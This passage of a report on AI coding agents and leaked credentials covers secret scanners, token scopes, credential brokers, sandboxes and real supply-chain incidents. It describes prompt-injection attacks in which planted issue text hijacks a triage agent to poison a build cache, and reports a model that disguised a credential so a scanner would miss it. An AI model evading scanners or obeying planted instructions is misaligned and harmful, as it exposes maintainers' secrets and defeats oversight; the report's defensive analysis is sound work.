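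Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, checked all 48,682 skills in another marketplace and confirmed only 22 that print a real secret. They counted a case only if the secret's actual value reached the output, not just its name or a masked version, and only about one in twenty of the cases they reviewed met that test. Their scan could miss printed secrets, so 22 is a minimum. Chen and colleagues' 73.5% counts individual flaws rather than skills, and one careless skill can contain many print statements. Secrets do leak through printing, but probably less often than that percentage suggests.

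Secrets in prompts are hard to track once they leave the machine. Most developers trust their model provider with their source code, but a key in a prompt is still another copy in someone else's systems. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found seven commercial providers sharing prompt caches, which save computation by reusing earlier work, between users. In experiments on other serving software, researchers showed that an attacker can sometimes use a shared cache to reconstruct another user's prompt. Some developers also reach models through intermediary services, and Jha and colleagues cite research on malicious ones that steal credentials from the traffic.

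An agent's host software may log every action in full, so a token that the agent passes to a tool ends up in a file on disk. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tests for this kind of leak in personal assistants that act on a user's computer. In one type of test, the agent correctly hides a credential in its visible reply, but the log still contains it. When the user later asks for help with a fault, the agent reads the log and repeats the credential. The agent's long-term memory can leak credentials in the same way. Software that an agent writes may also log secrets, for instance by recording whole web requests, including their access tokens.

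Agents can also leak secrets through comments and chat messages. An agent reporting a failed build in a pull-request comment may paste in error output that contains a token. GitHub checks such text when it passes through GitHub's own MCP server, but a tool that scans only commits will miss it. *IssueGuard* (2026) is a tool built to catch secrets in GitHub issue reports as people write them. Of the leaks that GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 28% occurred only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and just 4% appeared both there and in code. People were pasting keys into chats and tickets long before agents could, often while fixing something urgent. An agent with access to those tools can read the keys and copy them elsewhere.

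Repository scanners don't check network requests. Leaks through these requests are hard to detect because a program has to send its key to the service that issued it, and a theft may differ only in the destination address. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI systems and classed 43 cases as attacks, 44% of which tried to obtain the agent's secrets. In one case, a forged instruction told an issue-labeling agent to contact an outside server and reveal its settings. The study counts attempts, some of which may have been harmless probes, so it doesn't show how often agents comply.

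The build can also pack secrets into an artifact. GitGuardian found 23,000 secrets in container images on company registries that were open to the internet by mistake, and 15% of them still worked. Finding these secrets requires scanning the finished artifact.

Finally, a scanner can miss a committed secret because it doesn't know the secret's format. New services appear faster than detection rules for them. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in 2025 and says that keys from young AI companies are much more likely to get past GitHub's push protection. Coding agents make it easy to try new services, so developers who use them may commit undetected keys more often than most.

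### Deliberate evasion

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a long-running model altered a credential so that a scanner would not recognise it. No outside attacker was involved, and the model wrote in its comments to the user that the change was meant to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards on failures it already knew about.

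Secret scanners are designed to catch keys exposed by mistake. An agent trying to evade the scanner, or an attacker who has hijacked an agent, may disguise the key. More patterns or a better classifier will catch some disguises, but a capable agent can keep trying new ones. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against an ordinary mistake, but only weak evidence that no secret got out. If the agent might evade the scanner, it is safer to keep the credential where the agent can't read it, for example behind a credential broker.

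### When leaked keys keep working

A scanner's alert does little good unless someone revokes the key, and often nobody does. Each January, GitGuardian retests secrets from earlier years. Of those it had confirmed as working in 2022, just over 64% still worked in January 2026. That percentage excludes false alarms and keys that were already dead when GitGuardian found them.

The retests suggest that a secret that still works after a year is likely to keep working for a long time. GitGuardian found that 23% of the working secrets from 2025 had stopped working by the retest. The share of 2022 secrets that still worked fell from nearly 70% in January 2025 to just over 64% a year later, so only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working that year. At that rate, halving the number left would take nearly eight more years.

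These figures look much worse than the average of about 40 days that Help Net Security reports for revoking an exposed secret by hand, but the two probably describe different groups. An average time to revoke can only include owners who eventually revoked, while GitGuardian's retest also includes people who never saw an alert or ignored it.

Owners often have a practical reason not to revoke a leaked key. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories, a container image and a supplier's settings, and an owner who doesn't know where all the copies are can't tell what revoking it will break. GitGuardian examined data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines in late 2025, more than half of them build machines, and found that each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

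Deleting the visible copy is easier but achieves much less. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks they had found in agent skills, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with a secret written into the code. But other people had already forked, or copied, the projects. Secrets that developers had removed from 107 original repositories were still publicly readable in more than 50 forks.

Owners don't always act when warned about a leaked secret. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and those authorities revoked them.

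Suppose that at the company with 640 leaks, all the leaked keys work, the scanner finds 80% of them, and owners revoke a quarter of those found. The scanner then finds 512 keys and owners revoke 128, so 512 of the original 640 still work. With a perfect scanner and the same revocation rate, owners would revoke only 160. With the original scanner, they would revoke 384 if they revoked three quarters of the keys it found.

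Many teams that can't handle every alert at once start with the keys that pass a live check. That is sensible, but GitGuardian says that 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no such check. The rating is GitGuardian's own, and it sells a product that ranks alerts this way. Even so, the problem is real, because the internal database passwords that a live check can't reach may be the most damaging secrets.

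The maintainer of the date package should therefore revoke a leaked key at once, even if a release fails as a result, and clean up the repository's history last. Revoking the key is much easier if it served a single purpose and the maintainer knows where it was used.

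## How narrowly can an agent's access be limited?

The maintainer of the date package wants one change to one repository. An agent that runs under the maintainer's account can usually do much more, because it inherits whatever that account is logged in to. To narrow its access, the maintainer has to look at five properties of each token:

- which resources it opens, such as one repository or all of them
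- which actions it allows, such as reading, writing or publishing
- how long it works
- which services accept it
- whether a thief who copies it can use it from another computer

People easily overlook limits on where a token can be used. Most access tokens work for whoever holds them, but a service can make a copied token useless on its own by tying it to a cryptographic key that never leaves one machine, or by accepting it only from certain network addresses.

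### GitHub's four kinds of token

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token that developers create by hand. A classic personal token reaches every repository its owner can reach, and its permissions, called scopes, restrict only what the holder can do there. A fine-grained personal token covers only what a single user or organisation owns, and the developer can narrow it to a few named repositories.

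Programs can use two kinds of shorter-lived tokens. An app installed on a set of repositories can request installation tokens, which expire after an hour, according to GitHub. GitHub also creates a workflow token for each job in a CI workflow and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow.

| Token | Repositories | Actions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Every repository its owner can reach | Broad scopes, within the owner's own rights | No expiry required; GitHub removes it after a year without use |
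| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories of one owner, plus read access to all public ones | Separate permissions for code, pull requests, workflow files and so on | An expiry date, or none |
| App installation token | Up to 500 listed ones; without a list, all that the installation covers | Listed permissions; without a list, all that the app has | 1 hour |
| Workflow token | The one that contains the workflow | Permissions set for the workflow or job | Until the job ends, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the owner's |

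All four are for use with GitHub. Unless an organisation adds network restrictions, a thief can use any of them from another computer until it expires or somebody revokes it.

A short-lived token can still give very broad access. If an app requests an installation token without listing repositories or permissions, the token gets all the access the installation has. Fine-grained tokens can also allow more than a job needs. GitHub's documentation has links that fill in the token form for common jobs, and the link for updating code and opening a pull request also requests permission to edit workflow files. GitHub suggests removing that permission if the developer doesn't need it, but the developer has to notice it first. An agent fixing a date bug doesn't need it, and a hijacked agent could use it to rewrite the script that releases the package.

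Fine-grained tokens also don't work for contributing to a public project where the user isn't a member, for GitHub's own package registry, or for several organisations at once. Suppose the date bug comes from someone else's package, and the agent has to send that project a fix. If the maintainer uses a personal token for this, it has to be a classic one, which also gives access to all of the maintainer's own repositories. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps.

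When a job pushes code with GitHub's workflow token, the push doesn't start another workflow, so it won't trigger a release that normally runs after every push. GitHub introduced this rule to prevent endless loops. One exception is that a job can still start a workflow by requesting it directly, if the token has permission.

### Counting exposure

Suppose the agent has a token with write access to 40 repositories for 90 days. One way to measure its exposure is to multiply the number of repositories by the number of hours:

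40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours

A token for one repository that lasts an hour gives 1 repository-hour. In this example, shortening the lifetime reduces the total more than limiting the number of repositories. A token for one repository that lasts 90 days gives 2,160 repository-hours, while a token for all 40 repositories that lasts an hour gives 40.

This count measures the opportunity for misuse, which is a poor guide to harm. Malicious software can push a commit within seconds of finding a token. If that commit ends up in a release, the damage doesn't depend on whether the token had 59 minutes or 89 days left. The count also gives every repository equal weight, although one may hold a widely used package and the other 39 abandoned experiments.

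The count also doesn't separate good uses of a permission from bad ones. An agent needs write access to commit the date fix, and the same access lets it commit a back door. GitHub can check whether the token permits a change, but not why the agent is making it.

Suppose the agent can request a new one-hour token at any time for 90 days. A thief who copies one token has access for at most an hour, but an attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting new tokens and so has the full 2,160 repository-hours.

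Revoking a token may not end access immediately. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Aikido could use a deleted Google API key for up to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Deleted Amazon keys kept working for about four seconds. Google at first declined to change the delay, then reclassified it as an urgent bug.

### Keeping the real credential outside the sandbox

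A credential broker removes the token from the agent's surroundings altogether. Claude Code does this when it runs on the web. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* and the current documentation, a push works roughly as follows:

1. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Here it is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, on Anthropic's servers. It holds a temporary credential for that session but no GitHub token.
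2. When the agent pushes a commit, Git sends the request to a proxy, a server outside the sandbox that passes on traffic. Git identifies itself with the session credential.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request.
4. If the request is acceptable, the proxy adds the real GitHub token and forwards it.
5. GitHub applies the repository's own rules and accepts or rejects the push.

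GitHub would not accept a stolen session credential, so a thief would have to send requests through the proxy while the session lasted. Protection against misuse therefore depends on how much the proxy checks in the third step, and Anthropic's description of this has changed. On an earlier version of its security page, Anthropic said that it restricted pushes to the current working branch. It has since removed that statement, and now says that the proxy lets a session push branches but not push tags or delete branches, and that GitHub's rules determine which branches the session can push to.

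For the date package, this means the agent can't trigger a release by pushing a version tag. But if the project releases whatever reaches its main branch, the agent may still be able to trigger one. Anthropic warns that a branch rule doesn't stop the session if the connected GitHub access can bypass it. Maintainers often exempt themselves from their own rules, so a maintainer relying on a branch rule should check for an exemption before connecting an account.

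The proxy also protects only the GitHub credential. If the maintainer puts a database password in the cloud environment's variables so that the tests can run, the password is on the same machine as the agent. Secrets can also arrive with the code. When Claude Code can't fetch a project from GitHub, it may upload a copy from the developer's computer, including the history of every branch. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials, but the session still gets the committed versions, including any key that somebody committed last year. On Windows, the upload includes the uncommitted changes too, unless the developer uses the Linux subsystem.

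Other companies sell brokers that work with any agent. OneCLI describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to GitHub, obtains a one-hour installation token and adds it to each request. The agent never sees the token or the private key behind it. The gateway renews expired tokens automatically, so the one-hour limit doesn't stop a hijacked agent that keeps sending requests through it. The app's permissions and the gateway's own checks have to restrict that agent instead.

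### Letting the agent read and another job write

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside CI workflows, takes write access away from the agent. GitHub built the system because everything in a GitHub workflow shares one level of trust by default, so a hijacked agent could read authentication secrets, interfere with other tools and connect to any server (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

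In an agentic workflow, the agent's job has read-only permissions. The agent reads the bug report and the code, prepares a fix, and writes its proposed actions to a file in a fixed format. It might ask to open a pull request with its fix and to comment on the bug report. After the agent's job ends, GitHub runs a redaction step and a separate detection job. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detection job looks for secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection in the agent's output. Other jobs, which have write permission, carry out the requests only after these steps.

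Those jobs can carry out only the kinds of request the maintainer has configured. GitHub contrasts this with the usual workflow permissions, which allow a whole category of write operations. If a bug report contains an instruction to delete a branch, a hijacked agent can write "delete the branch" in its file, but no job exists to do it.

A harmful patch that looks like a date fix is much harder to stop. It arrives as an ordinary request to open a pull request, which the maintainer has allowed. The detection job may recognise it, but judging whether code is malicious is far less reliable than checking whether a request is on a list. A human reviewer can still reject the pull request, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically. With automatic merging, the agent's code can reach the main branch without a person reading it,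 even though the agent has no write token.

A broker suits work that requires several rounds with the code host, because the agent can push a commit, see a test fail on GitHub and push a correction. An agentic workflow writes the agent's changes to the code host after the agent has finished, so the agent can't respond to the result in the same run. This is inconvenient for a long task, but it means the checks run on a complete proposal. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a job that reads bug reports from strangers.

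### Defaults on a developer's own machine

Many developers run agents on their own computers, where no separate job holds the write permission. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. The user's rules about what to forbid or ask about still apply. In manual mode, Claude Code can read files but asks before editing them, running tests or executing most other commands.

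Auto mode spares the user many questions, but it depends on a model's judgement, which Jha and colleagues identified as a common weakness. Manual mode depends on the user's judgement, and the user may approve a command without realising how much it can do. Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

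The optional sandbox for shell commands is firmer, because the operating system enforces it. Anthropic says it blocks changes to files outside the working folder and sends network traffic through a proxy, which prompts the user about unfamiliar domains. It applies to any program that a command starts, so a test script can't escape the limits by launching another script. Blocking changes to files doesn't stop the agent from reading them, so a maintainer with an old cloud key on the laptop should also check that the agent can't read it.

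The sandbox's network limits matter most when the agent can read secrets. A rule that forbids a particular download command applies only to the command as written, and a program can usually connect to a server another way. Anthropic therefore recommends the network limits for restrictions that shouldn't depend on a command's wording.

### Permissions that end after each step

Shah and Kathrotia propose even narrower limits. Their defence, CompGuard, gives each tool its own permissions and withdraws them as soon as the tool finishes. It addresses the risks of an agent combining tools that are harmless on their own.

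An agent can leak a secret by combining two tools that each stay within their own limits. Suppose one tool checks a project's settings file and saves a report. It can read secrets but has no network access. Another sends reports to a team's chat. It has network access but no permission to read the settings file. If the report contains a password and the agent runs the first tool and then the second, the password leaves the machine. Shah and Kathrotia gave 32 such tools to five scanners that inspect one tool at a time, and the scanners flagged none of them.

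With CompGuard, each tool declares in advance which files, network domains and environment variables it needs. When the agent calls the tool, a supervisor program issues a lease, a temporary permission for only the items on that list, and starts the tool in a fresh process. Only one lease can be active at a time. When the tool finishes, the supervisor revokes the lease and kills the process and anything it started, so the next tool inherits no open connections. The operating system's kernel enforces the limits on files and network connections, so the agent can't get around them by rewording a command.

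Leases alone wouldn't stop the leak in the example, because the chat tool has a legitimate reason to read reports. CompGuard therefore also tracks where confidential values go. If a tool copies a password into a report, the supervisor records the link and blocks later attempts to send the report out. Of the eight kinds of attack Shah and Kathrotia tested, the kernel's limits stopped four, and the other four, including this one, required the tracking. Narrow permissions can combine to give broad access, which a maintainer who reviews each permission separately won't see.

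The tests consisted of 360 attack tasks and 200 ordinary ones. The attacks and half of the ordinary tasks used the same 32 tools, so CompGuard couldn't do well just by banning some of them. Shah and Kathrotia judged whether an attack had worked by comparing the files before and after each run and checking whether planted marker strings had left the sandbox. Without protection, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash model carried out between 72.9% and 84.5% of the 354 attacks that ran to completion. The newest version had the highest rate, probably because it was better at completing multi-step tasks.

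CompGuard blocked every attack that reached a forbidden action, but in two runs the tool had some effect before CompGuard stopped it. Eighteen bytes of a marker string reached a test listener on the same machine, and a tool altered a project settings file, which CompGuard then restored.

With CompGuard's limits, the agent solved 98 of 100 ordinary development tasks, compared with 91 without them. All nine failures without the limits were timeouts, and Shah and Kathrotia think the limits helped by cutting off pointless detours early. CompGuard wrongly blocked two tasks in which a tool sent random-looking text from a certificate to a status page. A cruder version, which treated a whole settings file as secret if any part of it was, wrongly blocked 10%. CompGuard raised no false alarms in 615 tool calls across the other 100 ordinary tasks, which involved diagnosing faults in cloud software.

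The checks added about 61 microseconds to each call, and starting a fresh process took about another 1.8 milliseconds. The model takes 1.5 to 3.5 seconds per turn, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

Shah and Kathrotia also tried a filter that checked only the text of commands. It did not reduce the success of attacks that slipped a command into a test script, because the agent read the error message and rewrote the command. The attacks succeeded in 19 of 30 runs with the filter and in 17 of the same 30 without it, a difference that could be chance.

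The perfect blocking rate also calls for some caution, because Shah and Kathrotia wrote both the attacks and the defence and tested only one family of models. An attacker who had studied CompGuard might do better, possibly by exploiting a weakness that Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge. CompGuard's proxy can read the name of the server that an encrypted request is addressed to but can't decrypt the request, so traffic to an approved hosting service might conceal a different destination. CompGuard also currently runs only on Linux and relies on accurate lists of what each tool needs. Jha and colleagues still list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open research problem.

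### The agent's own login

An agent also needs a login for the service that runs its model, which thieves also want. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores its login either in the operating system's credential store or in a plain text file, which OpenAI tells users to treat like a password.

On 27 May 2026, Aikido shared its findings about the npm package codexui-android, according to Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026). The package was a working web interface for using Codex remotely. Eriksen's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* reports that the package was clean for about its first month. Later versions read the Codex login file each time the program started and sent the contents to a server whose name resembled that of a well-known error-reporting service.

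The package had about 27,000 downloads a week, but that doesn't show how many logins it stole, since one user can download a package many times. The malicious code was only in the published package, so a developer who read the source in the public repository would not have found it. Two Android apps linked to the same author also installed the package. The Hacker News reports that the author first claimed to have lost access to the npm account. The author then replaced that statement with one saying that the affected functions were being removed and that no third party had received any credentials.

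The stolen file contained an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Eriksen says that Codex refresh tokens don't expire, which would let a thief impersonate the user indefinitely. That may be too simple, because *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex's code, includes a change by Eric Traut to handle refresh tokens that no longer work because they have expired, been revoked or already been used once.

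Even a single-use refresh token would be valuable to a thief. If each exchange returns a replacement, as is common, whoever makes the exchange first can keep renewing the access. Short-lived access tokens therefore offer little protection when the refresh token is in the same file. Uninstalling the package doesn't end the thief's access either, so an affected user has to revoke the login.

OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* recommends an API key instead of a personal login for automated workflows. For people who need to use their own account, it explains how to put the login file on the machine that runs the workflow, let Codex renew it, and save the new version for the next run. OpenAI limits this advice to trusted, private systems. That restriction makes sense because the login stays valid after each job ends, whereas GitHub's workflow token expires with its job.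 An API key is also a stored secret, but its owner can create one for a single workflow and revoke it without affecting anything else.

Keeping credentials away from the agent works here too. ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* explains that GitHub runs the agent in its own container, an isolated environment for a program, and never loads the model's API key into it. Another container holds the key, so malicious code running beside the agent has no credentials file to steal.

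### What narrow access costs

Every limit eventually blocks legitimate work. The agent may need to download a library from a domain that isn't on the allowlist while the maintainer is at lunch. It asks for permission and waits, and the maintainer comes back to an unfinished task. In Claude Code's manual mode, the maintainer can then approve the action once or allow it from then on. Permanent approval becomes more tempting with every prompt because it prevents the next interruption, but it also stays in force for later tasks that don't need it.

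It is less clear how often people give in to this temptation. Anthropic's security documentation mentions "prompt fatigue" and describes lists of commands that users can approve permanently, but it gives no figures for how many users approve commands this way or how much they allow.

GitHub's own rules also give users reasons to switch to a personal token. For a job that runs longer than 24 hours, GitHub tells users to replace the workflow token with a personal token or another method. A push with the workflow token starts no new workflow, which prevents automatic tests as well as releases. A maintainer who wants tests to run after the agent's push therefore has a reason to use a personal token, but this allows the push to start releases too.

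CompGuard's results suggest that strict limits don't have to mean constant approval prompts. None of the 200 ordinary tasks triggered one, but CompGuard requires human approval only before changes such as those to Git hooks or CI workflows, and evidently none of the tasks needed such a change. A maintainer who often asks an agent to repair the project's CI workflow would see many more prompts.

When a task needs more access, the maintainer can issue a second, short-lived token for that task and leave the usual one unchanged. The extra access then ends even if nobody revokes it.

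## Why can an agent with a small task still reach a release?

A token's permissions limit what its holder can do directly on one service, but not what other programs later do as a result. Suppose the date package has a second agent that only sorts bug reports. Its token lets it read the code and write to issues, so it can't push a commit or publish a package. But if the agent can also run commands, it may be able to leave a file where the release workflow will pick it up. The workflow would then run that file with its own permission to publish.

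An agent's authority includes everything its actions can influence. One common route to a release is the build cache, where CI workflows save downloaded packages to speed up the next run. Agent settings are another, because later sessions follow the permissions and instructions in them. An agent can also reach a release through code that the release workflow runs or logins stored on a developer's laptop.

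### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, describes a GitHub workflow that its maintainers added on 21 December 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude sorted incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Its GitHub token was narrow, with read-only access to the code and permission to write to issues.

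*Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, showed why the narrow token was not enough. GitHub gave all workflows on a repository's default branch access to the same cache, even workflows that didn't use it. Cline's workflow for publishing nightly test versions loaded saved packages from that cache and held the tokens for publishing to npm and two editor-extension stores. Someone who hijacked the sorting agent could plant altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly workflow to run them. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but it removes old entries when the cache is full, so an attacker could fill the cache and then replace the removed entries.

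The nightly tokens could also publish Cline's main releases. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, so one token works for all of that publisher's extensions. npm can limit a token to a single package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and main releases. Cline told Khan that its main release process required a maintainer's approval, and Khan noted that the process didn't use the cache. Neither precaution would stop someone who had copied a token, because they could publish from any computer without running the release workflow.

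Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, followed his planted instruction every time. He worked out the later steps from Cline's workflow files and his earlier research on caches. He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

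Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it checked showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and Open VSX, one of the two extension stores. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that all its earlier tokens no longer worked.

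On 17 February, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish cline@2.3.0. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Users and build machines downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours before Cline released a clean version and warned people not to use the bad one, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026).

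Rizwan rates the impact as low and says Cline delivered no malicious code. Likhith was more alarmed, because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and normally runs as a permanent background service. But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, says the script neither installed nor started that service. The harm seems to have been small, but only because of what the intruder chose to deliver. The same token could have delivered a program that steals passwords.

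### What is known about the intruder

Khan's demonstration does not establish that a bug report hijacked the agent and led to the theft of the token used in the February release. The Hacker News describes Khan's attack chain and adds that "this is exactly what happened", although the same article says that nobody knows who was behind the release. Rizwan more carefully explains how the weakness could have exposed the tokens and says that a third party used the npm token, but does not say how that person got it.

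Some evidence supports the middle of the chain. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February with a telltale sign of a cache-tampering tool he had published. He thinks somebody poisoned Cline's cache. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it. No public evidence establishes that the person who tampered with the cache was also the anonymous correspondent or the publisher of version 2.3.0, or that those two were the same person.

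Likhith and Rizwan also disagree about how Cline published before the incident. Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived identity from a named workflow instead of a stored token. Rizwan lists publishing only this way among the changes Cline made afterwards, and Khan found a stored npm token in the nightly workflow. Perhaps Cline used trusted publishing for its main releases and kept the old token for nightly ones. npm still accepted the token, which is why Plate advises maintainers who adopt trusted publishing to also disable token-based publishing.

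### Where the chain could have broken

The weakness involved several separate decisions, and a different choice at almost any of them would have prevented the release.

| What made the attack possible | What would have stopped it there | What Cline did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text reached an agent with a shell | Only the tools needed to read files and handle issues | Removed the agent |
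| The agent's job could write to the shared cache | A read-only cache for that job | Removed the job |
| The nightly release loaded files from the cache | A fresh build for every release | Stopped using caches in jobs with publishing credentials |
| The nightly token could publish main releases | A separate package and publisher for nightly versions | Not among the changes Rizwan lists |
| The npm token worked from any computer | Trusted publishing, with token publishing turned off | Moved all npm releases to trusted publishing |
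| Cline deleted the wrong token | A test that the exposed token no longer worked | Now requires such a test |

The first two rows apply only if the intruder came in through the sorting agent. The third is more robust, because a release job that ignores the cache is safe no matter who poisoned it. Khan argues that the integrity of a release is worth more than the few minutes a cache saves.

A quicker answer to Khan's report would probably have worked too. The first suspicious nightly run came 30 days after he sent it.

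GitHub has since changed the default in the second row. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a rule GitHub introduced in June. When an event that outsiders can cause starts a workflow on the default branch, the workflow can read the cache but not save to it. The rule now covers jobs started by a new issue, like Cline's. If such a job tries to save to the cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues.

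The rule depends on what triggered the job, which is an imperfect guide to what the job reads. Scheduled jobs keep write access. If the maintainer of the date package has an agent sort the day's bug reports every evening, the agent reads text from strangers, as Cline's did, and can still write to the cache. In September, GitHub added a setting called cache-mode, which *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes as a least-privilege control on the cache. GitHub's code scanner can also search a project's workflows for unprivileged jobs that could poison a cache used by privileged ones.

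### One infected laptop

A developer's machine, like a cache, can connect unrelated tasks. Nx Console is an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. On 18 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version under a real contributor's name.

Hsu's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a routine package installation a week earlier, in a project that didn't belong to Nx. One of the packages had been published that same day in the compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The project had a rule against installing versions less than seven days old, and this one was 77 minutes old. But the project also required an old version of its installer, pnpm, that didn't support the rule and ignored it without warning.

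The malicious package took the contributor's login for GitHub's command-line tool. Hsu says any program running under the contributor's account could have obtained it. Fifty seconds after the installation began, the attacker used the login to push a commit to one of Nx's repositories. The login could change code but couldn't read the organisation's secrets, so the commit added a workflow designed to collect them.

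Any core contributor could publish Nx Console without a second person's approval. Nx already required approval for some of its other projects but had overlooked this one. A maintainer noticed the malicious version only because Microsoft's extension store emails publishers about each upload. The maintainer withdrew it 11 minutes after the email arrived and about 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX sends no such email, and the malicious version stayed there for about 36 minutes. In an early analysis, *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, Kurmi (2026) put the exposure at 11 minutes and said that Open VSX was unaffected, but Hsu reports 41 downloads there.

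A release available for only a few minutes can still reach users when their editors update extensions automatically. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. The two counts aren't directly comparable because one installation can be activated repeatedly, and Nx suspects that Microsoft's figure may also leave out updates. Nx and Microsoft were still trying to reconcile the numbers when Hsu wrote.

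The malicious extension ran when a developer opened a project. It searched for GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys, the contents of password managers and Claude Code's settings. Kurmi thinks it may be one of the first such programs to look for an AI assistant's configuration. Besides finding any keys in these settings, an attacker can learn which commands the agent will run without asking.

The day after the attack, GitHub disclosed that intruders had copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories after a poisoned editor extension infected an employee's device. GitHub didn't name the extension. Nx's chief executive said Nx was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of its malicious version, so a connection is likely but unconfirmed.

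Hsu argues that removing any one of four weaknesses would have broken the attack chain: the TanStack compromise, the ignored age rule, the readable login or the single-person release. That seems right for the malicious extension, but a second approver would have stopped only the release. The attacker would still have had the login and any secrets reachable through it. Nx now requires approval from someone other than the person who starts the release. It has also banned direct use of GitHub's command-line tool on developers' machines.

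Hsu's account doesn't involve a coding agent, but an agent that installed the same packages on that laptop would have exposed the same login, even if the agent's own token had narrow permissions.

### Configuration that grants access

Many projects now store their agent's configuration files in the repository with the code. They may contain instructions, skills, commands to run automatically, MCP servers to start and lists of actions the agent may take without asking. A change to one of these files can give every later session more access without anyone issuing a new token.

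Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, measured how often such files contain risky permissions or dependencies. They looked for public GitHub repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, and narrowed 9,295 candidates to 3,171. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were setups that combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers. They scanned each repository at a fixed commit and used a second program to check the scanner's findings. A language model judged the disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

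They found at least one of three security exposures in 409 of the 2,660 setups, or 15.4%. The categories overlap:

- 260 setups started an MCP server from a package without fixing its version. This was 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of those that configured MCP servers.
- 101 setups (3.8%) had a skill that approved broad use of tools in advance.
- 67 setups (2.5%) had settings that let the agent run a broad class of commands without asking, such as any Python program.

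Unpinned package versions are the clearest case of indirect authority. Whoever controls the package can change what the agent's machine runs without changing the configuration file that was reviewed. Pinning the version prevents this, although the package may depend on others that aren't pinned.

The 15.4% is not the share of agents that an attacker could take over, because a broad permission may be intentional, a sandbox may contain it, and some of these files may never be used. The sample also over-represents projects that publicise their agent tools and leaves out those with very little configuration. The figure could also be too low, because Kapner and colleagues did not measure how many exposures their scanner missed.

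The findings depend heavily on the details of each product. The scanner had treated unrestricted approval of a common file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can start other programs. The second program made the same mistake, so the two agreed. Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings because Claude Code's documentation says that such an approval doesn't cover the command's dangerous options. The human reviewer agreed with the overall results in 93.3% of cases, but with the model's verdicts on the disputed cases, which mattered most, in only 70.7%.

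### Approving every file that controls a run

Requiring a person's approval before a release is a common remedy, and Nx adopted it. But an approval often covers a single file or command, and the run that follows reads many other files. In the date package, a maintainer might approve the release workflow. That workflow runs a build script, which reads a list of files to include. Someone could then change the script or the list without touching the approved workflow.

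Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, proposes that an approval should cover what he calls the authority set, meaning every file in the repository that the run is configured to read. If A is the authority set and S is the set of files the approval covers, then the approval is:

- sound if A ⊆ S, so that it covers every file that matters
- exact if S = A, so that it covers nothing else

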